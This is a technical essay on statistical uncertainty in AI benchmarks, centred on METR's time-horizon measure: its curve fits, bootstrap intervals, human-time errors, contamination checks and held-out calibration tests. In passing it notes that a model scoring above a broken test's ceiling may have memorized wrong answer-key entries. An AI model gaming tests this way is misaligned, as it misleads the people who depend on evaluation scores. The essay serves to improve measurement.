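*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of the study, concludes that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten are often needed. This is good advice for measuring the range of opinion, but for the majority vote in these three collections, one or two raters per item worked best. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

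The large numbers of raters also depend on how the simulator works. On DICES, 500 ratings at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations. That can be enough when the disturbance affects items generally, but real failures often occur on particular kinds of request, which six conversations would probably miss. Pandita and colleagues did not try other kinds of disturbance or check their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

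The simulator also treated ratings of different items as independent, although one person usually rates many items. A strict rater is more likely to call any of them harmful, so each rater's scores form a cluster. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), allowed for this on the Toxicity data, where the same raters had scored batches of 20 comments. The number of ratings needed to detect a difference rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures and at least doubled on the other four.

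### Broken tasks and wrong answer keys

Some mistakes are in the test itself. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as failures, and nobody can pass a task that is missing a necessary file. Other faults allow bad work to pass, as when a software project's automatic tests accept code that its maintainers would reject. The human completion times used to calculate METR's time horizons are also noisy.

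If the grader marks every correct answer wrong on a share $b$ of the tasks, an AI model with a true success rate of $\theta$ scores $\theta(1-b)$. If ten of 500 tasks are faulty in this way, a perfect model scores 98%. A model that fails 0.5% of the sound tasks appears to fail 2.5% of the time, and one that fails 0.1% appears to fail 2.1%. The second model is five times as reliable, but their scores differ by only 0.4 percentage points. A score clearly above 98% is suspicious, because a model can exceed that ceiling by memorizing the wrong answers in the key.

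When an AI model passes almost every task, the quickest check is to review every failure. Suppose a model fails 15 of the 500 tasks, and all ten faulty tasks are among them. Without those ten, it has 5 failures in 490, or 1.0%, with a Wilson interval from 0.4% to 2.4%. But reviewing only failures can only make the model look more reliable, because it can't uncover wrong answers that the grader passed. The tester also has to check some of the 485 passes. If 100 of them are chosen at random and all are correct, then by the rule of three, up to about 3% of passes could still be wrong, which is three times the corrected failure rate.

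## Allowing for the statistical model: the case of METR's time horizons

The scores discussed so far are averages of graded answers. For some other headline figures, the tester fits a curve to the grades and reads the result off it, so the curve's shape is another source of error. The best-documented example is the *50% time horizon*, which is how long humans take to complete tasks at which, according to the fitted curve, an AI model would succeed half the time. METR, a California non-profit that tests AI agents, uses it to track how quickly their abilities grow.

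Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the leading horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since published data, code and several accounts of the method's weaknesses, so outsiders can work out how much each assumption matters.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. An AI model with that horizon can have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in the first version of the test. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

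### From task results to a horizon

Version 1.1 of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest just under 30 hours. METR usually sets a task's length by paying skilled people to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate for them.

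The AI model attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then assumes that the chance of passing, $p$, depends on the task's length, $t$, as follows:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

This is a *logistic curve* with two parameters. The first, $h$, is the 50% horizon, because the odds of passing are even when $t = h$. The second, $\beta$, is the slope, which determines how fast the chance of passing falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, doubling the task length halves the odds of passing.

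METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely, by maximizing

$$\sum_i w_i\big[S_i\ln p_i+(1-S_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $S_i$ is the share of attempts at task $i$ that passed. The weight $w_i$ is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. With equal weights, it would count as much as 16.

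The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The table shows how much the slope matters when the 50% horizon is 12 hours.

| Slope | Success on 1-minute tasks | On 1-hour tasks | On 24-hour tasks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 98.1% | 82% | 40% | 1.2 hours |
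| 1.0 | 99.9% | 92% | 33% | 3.0 hours |

The two AI models have the same 50% horizon, but someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five could trust the second with tasks two and a half times as long. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6.

METR calculates a 95% interval with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random, with replacement, then tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It then recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

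This procedure accounts well for the clustering described earlier and for chance in the selection of METR's tasks. But every repetition fits the same kind of curve to the same recorded human times, so the interval leaves out any error from the shape of the curve and any consistent error in the times. The procedure also assumes that human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI.

### A different set of tasks

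METR examined these assumptions in a note of 20 March 2026 and concluded that the choice of tasks was still the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

For example, between versions 1.0 and 1.1, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, added 73 and revised 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR compares old and new estimates for seven AI models. Six of the new estimates are inside the old intervals, and the one for GPT-4 is just below its old interval. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because versions 1.0 and 1.1 share most of their tasks.

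The bootstrap treats the tasks as random draws from one population. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. With the new tasks, the doubling time for AI models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

METR also moved the test to new software. On the original tasks, this changed the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164 and for OpenAI's o3 from 94 to 78. Some of the change is chance, but when METR compared scores task by task, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under the old software.

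### The shape of the curve

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fits also contained a mistake. The program penalised steep slopes. Statisticians use this kind of penalty, called *regularisation*, to stop a fitted curve from following noise, but here it made every curve a little too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

A shallow slope raises the horizon of a strong AI model because the 50% point lies beyond most of the data. Suppose a model passes 75% of attempts at two-hour tasks and the test has few longer tasks. A curve through that point reaches 50% at 6 hours with a slope of 1.0 and at 12.5 hours with a slope of 0.6. For a weak model that passes 25% of attempts at two-hour tasks, the same slopes give horizons of 40 minutes and 19 minutes. So the penalty raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones.

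Failures on very easy tasks also make the fitted curve shallower. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1.0, the curve gives a one-minute task a failure rate of about 1 in 700. A single failure there reduces the log-likelihood by 6.6, compared with only 0.7 for a failure on a 12-hour task. Lowering the slope to 0.6 shrinks the reduction from the easy failure to 4.0, so a few careless mistakes on trivial tasks can change the estimate for tasks that take a day.

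METR demonstrated this by editing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. An earlier METR note on the limitations of time horizons describes the reverse problem, in which better results on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. With only two parameters, the curve can't fit both ends of the data separately.

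The March note tried eleven alternatives. One gives every AI model the same slope, and another multiplies the predicted success rate by 0.995, so that an occasional failure on a trivial task has little effect on the fit. Others use a curve with thicker tails or average the success rates of tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the horizon estimates from the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. Across recent AI models, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

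The version with a shared slope predicted held-out task families best. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time and found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, although a safety case might need one. In its limitations note, METR estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with mistakes in far fewer than 1% of them. If broken tasks limited every AI model to a 98% success rate, as in the example of faulty tasks above, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

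### Thirty-four public tasks

Anyone can read 34 of the 228 tasks online, along with their solutions, so contamination could have raised some horizons. METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, some up and some down. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the difference comes from five long research tasks that METR took from a larger set called RE-Bench. On four of these, the previous model, Opus 4.5, passed between 0% and 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%.

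Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. The model also does well on other tasks that involve making a program faster or more accurate, like most of those in RE-Bench. METR considers the high scores legitimate. If they are, the 40% fall mostly shows how much a few long tasks can affect the estimate, and a tester who had started with only the private tasks would have published 7 hours without doing anything wrong.

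### Errors in the human times

Two programmers can take very different times over the same task. The March note models each successful time as the true length multiplied by a random error, so that

$$\ln t_{\text{recorded}} = \ln t_{\text{true}} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N\!\left(0,\ \frac{0.78^2}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of successful attempts. One person's time then has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true length. With four people, the factor is about 1.6. For an expert's estimate, METR puts the standard deviation of the error at 1.05, so 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest tasks are the least certain, because people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Experts estimated the other 26.

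Errors in human times bias the horizons as well as adding scatter. A very long recorded time is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, so Opus 4.6's successes on tasks with such times raise its 50% horizon too much. The errors also make the curve shallower, which tends to lower the 80% horizon.

METR estimated the size of the effect with a method called *SIMEX*, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the recorded times, but a program can add more and measure what happens:

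1. Add random errors with $\lambda$ times the variance of the errors already there, and refit the curve on 200 such datasets.
2. Repeat for several values of $\lambda$ and fit the trend $\text{horizon}_\lambda/\text{horizon}_{\text{observed}} = e^{b\lambda}$.
3. Extend the trend back to $\lambda=-1$, where the errors would vanish. The corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by $e^{-b}$.

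For Opus 4.6, $b$ is about 0.45, and the correction lowers the horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The table shows the result for four kinds of curve. The uncorrected figures are calculated from METR's percentages.

| Curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
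| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Weibull (borrowed from survival analysis) | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

After the correction, the four curves agree much more closely. Part of the apparent disagreement about shape may have come from differences in how sensitive each curve is to errors in the human times.

The correction is very uncertain because it extends a trend beyond the data. When METR added about as much error as the times already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%. METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. A cruder check, recording every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours, lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

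Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons instead. Suppose three people finish a task in about 4 hours and three others give up after 8. METR records 4 hours, although the typical person needed longer. It leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, and horizons rose by 28 to 47%. If this increase could simply be multiplied with METR's correction, Opus 4.6's horizon would be back at 10 or 11 hours.

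### Does staying inside the interval settle the matter?

METR found that horizons generally stayed inside the published intervals when it made reasonable changes to the method. For Opus 4.6, the published interval was 5 to 66 hours, and the lowest figure in the table, 5.2 hours, is just inside it.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the changes lower the 50% horizon, which suggests a bias. If 7.6 hours is the better estimate for Opus 4.6, the interval should shift too. With the same proportions, it would run from about 3 to 42 hours.

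The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.66 on a logarithmic scale, so a bias of 0.45 is about 0.7 standard errors. If that bias remains, the coverage formula given earlier implies that the interval would contain the true horizon about 89% of the time, not much below 95%. If METR added enough tasks to narrow the interval to a factor of two in each direction but didn't improve the human times, the same bias would be about 1.3 standard errors, and coverage would fall to 75%. The assumptions look harmless for Opus 4.6 mainly because the test has so few long tasks, which makes the published interval wide.

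### Why intervals widen at the top of the suite

To estimate a 50% horizon well, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it. A strong AI model fails few of the long tasks, so the data give only a rough idea of the task length at which its success rate drops below half. If a bootstrap repetition happens to leave out several of the failures, the fitted curve hardly falls and reaches 50% only at a very long task length.

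In version 1.0, Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours. The upper end was 4.4 times the estimate, and the estimate was 2.6 times the lower end. Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes.

The interval soon widened again with Opus 4.6. Its upper end, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the logistic curve holding at lengths where METR has no data. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours, its value before the March correction, to 8 or 20. His colleague David Rein also described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

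In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower, compared with 13 times for Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview's horizon is no better measured, because the suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more. A steeper fitted curve can produce a narrower interval even where the data are thinner, because the bootstrap assumes that the curve has the right form. METR's chart carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite, which is more informative than the interval.

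Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it.

### The suite of November 2026

METR replaced its chart on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has tasks that should take people far longer than any in version 1.1, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

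*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A working week is longer than any task in version 1.1, so the new estimates depend on the new tasks. These remove the worst of the extrapolation but make the accuracy of long task lengths even more important. If experts estimate these lengths about as accurately as they estimated the earlier ones, a task recorded as 40 hours could easily have a true length of 10 hours or 160.

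In one of the open-ended tasks, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. With no successes, a logistic curve never crosses 50%, so a task like this can give an upper bound on the success rate but not a horizon. The result also depends on the judgment of a few people, whose disagreements add the kind of error discussed in the last section. On another open-ended task, scoring philosophical arguments, the AI models did worse than people.

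### The right scale for difficulty

Even exact human times might not measure what makes a task hard for AI. METR's limitations note reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and an AI model's success rate. The note's author says he still doesn't know why, since price should roughly follow hours of work.

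The choice of human testers also matters. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR says that its testers are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but that they probably take longer than an expert would in their own job because they start without knowing the project. A two-hour task in the suite is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an expert who knows the project. This is a sensible standard, but most readers of the chart have a different one in mind. Analysts who have compared the chart with company data, as in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, find far shorter horizons on real research work.

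Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR's 80% horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length and are therefore about ten times too long. Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task, but half of all one-hour tasks are much easier than that and half are much harder. Its chance might be 97% on the easier tasks and 35% on the harder ones. The average is 66%, so the horizon for an average success rate of 80% must be shorter than an hour.

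The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold reduction is probably too large. METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the fitted success rates already average over much of the difference between them. For Opus 4.6, a method that averages nearby success rates without assuming a logistic shape gives an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, almost the same as the logistic curve's 70. A horizon of 7 minutes would be hard to reconcile with that result. The re-analysis could still be right about a wider population of tasks than METR's suite, but that would be a different target quantity.

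### Too wide or too narrow

Critics have attacked METR's intervals from both sides. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot*, another LessWrong post, pointed to the interval for Opus 4.5, from under 2 hours to over 20, and said there isn't enough data for reliable conclusions. An interval that wide seems useless for telling two AI models apart, even when everyone who has used both agrees which is better.

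To compare models, though, readers are using each model's own interval when they need an interval for the ratio of the horizons. In version 1.1, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes (interval 74 to 201) and Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729). These intervals overlap, but the ratio of the two horizons is 2.6. Even if we treat the errors as independent, the 95% interval for that ratio is roughly 1.1 to 6.4, which excludes equal horizons.

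The errors in the two horizons aren't independent, because both AI models attempted the same tasks. If the suite contains too many easy long tasks, both horizons are too high. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the ratio narrows to between 1.4 and 5.0. Miller described the same gain from pairing for ordinary test scores. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each AI model, so its published intervals don't include this gain. An analyst can get it from METR's data by drawing the same tasks for both models in every bootstrap repetition.

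The limitations note says intervals for comparisons are only "a bit smaller" and warns against caring whether a new AI model is 10% or 20% above the last one. Pairing doesn't remove differences that are specific to one model, such as Opus 4.6's success on RE-Bench.

The opposite criticism is that the intervals are too narrow because METR treats the human times as known. The Bayesian re-analysis also treats them as known, a limitation its author acknowledges and attributes to a lack of raw data. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and found that it widened the intervals by only 14%.

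That is a small increase for such large errors, perhaps because the usual interval already includes much of their random scatter. Each task has its own error, so when the bootstrap resamples tasks, it also resamples their errors.

ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error shared by all the tasks, and as large as the typical difference between two people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If METR's testers as a group were that much slower than the experts a reader has in mind, an estimate of 12 hours would mean about 5 hours of expert work. As a rough illustration, combining a 2.3-fold margin with an independent 2-fold sampling margin gives a total margin of about 3-fold.

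So the published intervals are too wide for judging which of two AI models is ahead, but too narrow for a claim about hours of expert work. A developer who sets a safety threshold at, say, a 40-hour horizon relies on a claim about hours of expert work, unless they define the threshold by METR's task suite and human times.

A shared error has little effect on the growth rate. If every recorded time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But an error that affects only long tasks would change the trend, since only recent AI models have horizons in that range. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the long tasks lack human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler also raises the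 possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

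## Testing stated intervals against held-out data

Analysts can test whether their intervals are too wide or too narrow. They hide some of the results, fit the statistical model to the rest, predict an interval for each hidden result, and count how many hidden results fall inside their intervals. If the intervals are calibrated, 90% intervals will contain about 90% of the hidden results. Repeating this procedure until every result has been hidden once is called *cross-validation*.

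### What to hold out

The choice of what to hide determines which claim the test can support.

| Held out | What good coverage supports |
|---|---|
| Single questions | Predictions for more questions from the families already in the test set |
| Whole task families | Predictions for new families by the same builders |
| Whole test sets | Predictions for tasks that other people built |
| Later AI models | Forecasts of AI models that nobody has tested yet |

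*BRIDGE* (2026) holds out whole test sets. It uses METR's tasks to learn how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time humans take to complete it, then estimates that time for tasks in four other test sets, including SWE-bench Verified and the cybersecurity test Cybench.

When questions are related, hiding one at a time makes a statistical model look better than it is, because the remaining data include questions similar to the hidden one. Suppose an AI model averages 60% over many families of five tasks. Family averages have a standard deviation of 20 points, and tasks vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of 10 points. An analyst who predicts one hidden task from the other four in its family will typically be off by 11 points, so intervals of plus or minus 18 points will contain about 90% of the hidden scores. For a task from a new family, the analyst can use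 only the overall average, and the typical error is 22 points. The same intervals will then contain only 59% of the scores.

An interval for a new result must also be wider than an interval for an average. With 25 families whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average has a standard error of 4 points and a 95% margin of about 8. The next family's score will vary around that average by 20 points, so its *prediction interval* has a margin of

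$$1.96 \times 20 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{25}} \approx 40 \text{ points.}$$

Adding families would shrink the margin of 8 towards zero, but the margin of 40 would never fall below 39. An analyst who checked the narrow interval against individual family scores would find only about 30% of them inside, even though the interval is valid for the average.

The same applies to repeating a whole test. For the AI model that failed on 30 of 500 prompts, the margin for the true failure rate was 2.1 points. The margin for its failure rate on another 500 prompts is 2.9 points, which is √2 times as large.

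### Thirteen hits out of twenty

Suppose an analyst gives a 90% prediction interval for an AI model's score on each of 20 held-out families, and 13 of the scores fall inside. If the intervals were calibrated and the cases independent, the chance of 13 hits or fewer would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{13}\binom{20}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{20-k} \approx 0.0024,$$

or about 0.2%. The intervals are almost certainly overconfident. It is much less clear by how much, since the Wilson interval for the true coverage runs from 43% to 82%.

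If all seven scores that missed their intervals fell below them, the predictions are probably biased upwards, and wider intervals would only hide the bias. If some fell above and some below, the intervals are probably just too narrow.

Twenty cases can discredit a claim of 95% or 99% coverage but provide little support for one. Even if all 20 scores fall inside their intervals, the true coverage could be as low as 86%. Intervals with 95% coverage would produce 20 hits out of 20 about 36% of the time, so a perfect result is only weak evidence that coverage is 99% rather than 95%. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95%, an analyst needs 59 cases without a miss, and to show that it is at least 99%, 299.

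Testing more AI models on the same families adds less evidence than it appears to. Testing 20 models on 20 families gives 400 scores, but a family that is unexpectedly hard for one model is probably hard for the others too. The scores are therefore clustered by family, and the effective number of cases may be closer to 20 than to 400.

### Why coverage is not enough

An interval from 0% to 100% always contains the score. An analyst could get exactly 90% coverage by stating that interval nine times out of ten and an interval that cannot contain the score the tenth time. A test of stated intervals therefore needs to combine coverage with a measure that favors narrower intervals.

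One such measure for 90% intervals, where lower scores are better, adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The interval from 0 to 100 always scores 100. An interval 40 points wide that misses one time in ten, by 3 points, scores 46 on average, which is better despite the misses.

For pass-or-fail results, the statistical model usually predicts a probability $p$ of passing. With $y = 1$ for a pass and $y = 0$ for a failure, two common measures are

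$$\text{Brier score} = (y-p)^2, \qquad \text{log score} = -y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

Lower is again better. Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that an analyst gets the best average score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score, this follows from a little algebra. If the true probability is $q$, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. For a true probability of 70%, the average is 0.21 for an analyst who says 70%, 0.25 for one who says 50% and 0.27 for one who says 95%.

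The log score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an AI model fails a task that the analyst gave it a 99.9% chance of passing, the Brier score is almost 1, its maximum, while the log score is 6.9 and has no maximum. A few such failures can determine which statistical model has the better log score, so it is worth checking whether the same model also has the better Brier score.

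### Held-out tests of METR's curves

In its March 2026 note, METR used both scores to compare ways of fitting a time horizon. For each AI model and task family, it removed all of that AI model's attempts at the family, refitted the curve and predicted the removed results.

The logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted best on both scores. METR reached this version by pulling each AI model's slope increasingly hard towards the average, and the predictions kept improving until all the slopes were the same. A separate slope for each AI model apparently adds more noise than information. Sharing the slope lowers the headline estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 8.4. Several other curves did about as well as METR's usual one, so the comparison doesn't show which shape is right.

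In METR's procedure, other AI models' attempts at the hidden family could influence the shared slope, which might give the shared-slope version a small advantage. Nguyen and Fithian avoided this by hiding families from all the AI models at once. They divided the 79 families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and compared the results on 12 measures. The shared slope did better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of them.

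METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. To improve on this shared slope, Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight line with a *spline*, a flexible curve that can bend but, in their version, never falls. A second version adds *item-response theory*, the name used in educational testing for statistical models of ability and difficulty like NIST's. It allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and tasks in the same family to resemble one another.

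The 12 measures combine four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian used the log score, the Brier score, and two scores that depend only on the time horizon, one for the 80% horizon and one for the 50% horizon. The 80% score adds a penalty of 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the AI model's 80% horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. These penalties balance where the AI model succeeds 80% of the time, so a horizon that is too long or too short gets a larger total penalty. The 50% score does the same for the 50% horizon.

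Both new versions had better average scores than the shared slope on all 12 measures, across 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The measures all use the same data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. For most individual AI models, the interval around the improvement includes zero.

The gain is largest for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Some of the new horizons in this range fall outside METR's published 95% intervals. The bootstrap could not have revealed this problem, because every repetition assumed the straight line. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly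 the same.

Nguyen and Fithian also checked whether repeated attempts vary as much as the usual calculation assumes. If attempts were independent, given the fitted chance of success, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one AI model at one task would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Repeated attempts therefore provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would, and a prediction interval for the number of passes would be too narrow if it were calculated as though they were independent.

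None of these tests measures the coverage of METR's intervals, because nobody can observe the true horizon. They score predictions of passes and failures, which METR can observe. The closest thing to a coverage test is METR's (2026) comparison of its estimates before and after it enlarged its suite, but this covers only seven AI models and the two suites overlap heavily. A better test would compare the old estimates with estimates from the added tasks alone, allowing for sampling error in both.

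Held-out data also lose value with repeated use. METR compared about a dozen curves on the same families, so the best one will look a little better than it is. Nguyen and Fithian's confirmation used different splits but the same suite. The tasks METR added in November 2026 would provide a fresh test if the analyst fixes the statistical model before looking at the results.

### Forecasts of later AI models

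Some safety judgments depend on forecasts about AI models that don't exist yet. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held, partly by extrapolating time horizons aggressively over the next six months. It could not rule out a break in the trend. Such forecasts can be scored later if the forecaster states an interval.

In February 2026, before METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6, one forecaster used scores on other tests to predict that its time horizon would be about 8.7 hours. He predicted 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. Soon afterwards, adding the scores of one new AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to the same calculation reversed the order of the two. METR's estimates, after the March correction, were 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.8 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the first forecast was lower than METR's estimate and the second was higher,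 each by a factor of about 1.4. The forecaster gave no intervals that could be tested against these results. METR's own intervals, 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and 3.2 to 14.3 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, contain the forecasts, so the measurements are too uncertain to show that either forecast was wrong.

In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) fitted a line relating time horizons to an overall ability score and predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. He then refitted the line on 1,000 random subsets of the AI models released since OpenAI's o1. The middle 90% of the resulting predictions ran from 14.5 to 21.5 hours, with a median of 17.8.

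That range shows how much the line moves when the data change. It leaves out how far a new AI model may fall from the line, so it is closer to a confidence interval than a prediction interval. In Donahue's table, the line gives about 9 hours for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro, while METR measured 12, 4.9 and 3.7. Two of the three measurements fall outside the range of about 20% either way, even though all three helped to fit the line. Changing the shape of the line moved the forecast for Mythos Preview from 7.7 hours to 27. METR's later interval for an early version of that AI model, 8.5 to 55 hours, contains the whole forecast range, so this forecast can't be counted as a hit or a miss either.

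A much larger set of stated intervals comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyses a survey of 421 people. Respondents predicted the values of several measures at the end of 2025, and some added 80% intervals.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
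| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

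Across the five test sets, 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the outcome. This apparently near-perfect calibration rests on only five outcomes, because everyone who answered a question was predicting the same one. A year of unusually fast progress would have moved all five in the same direction. The respondents did worse on revenue. They were mostly people with a strong interest in AI who chose to take part. After publication, Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, so some intervals counted as containing the outcome may no longer contain it.

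The same survey asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its models' official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three outcomes are weak evidence, but the largest error was underestimating the chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the most dangerous category.

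Researchers can get more cases by predicting the scores of many AI models at once. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open-weight models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should not exceed. They fitted this limit on models from one period, usually three months long, and counted how many models from the next period stayed below it.

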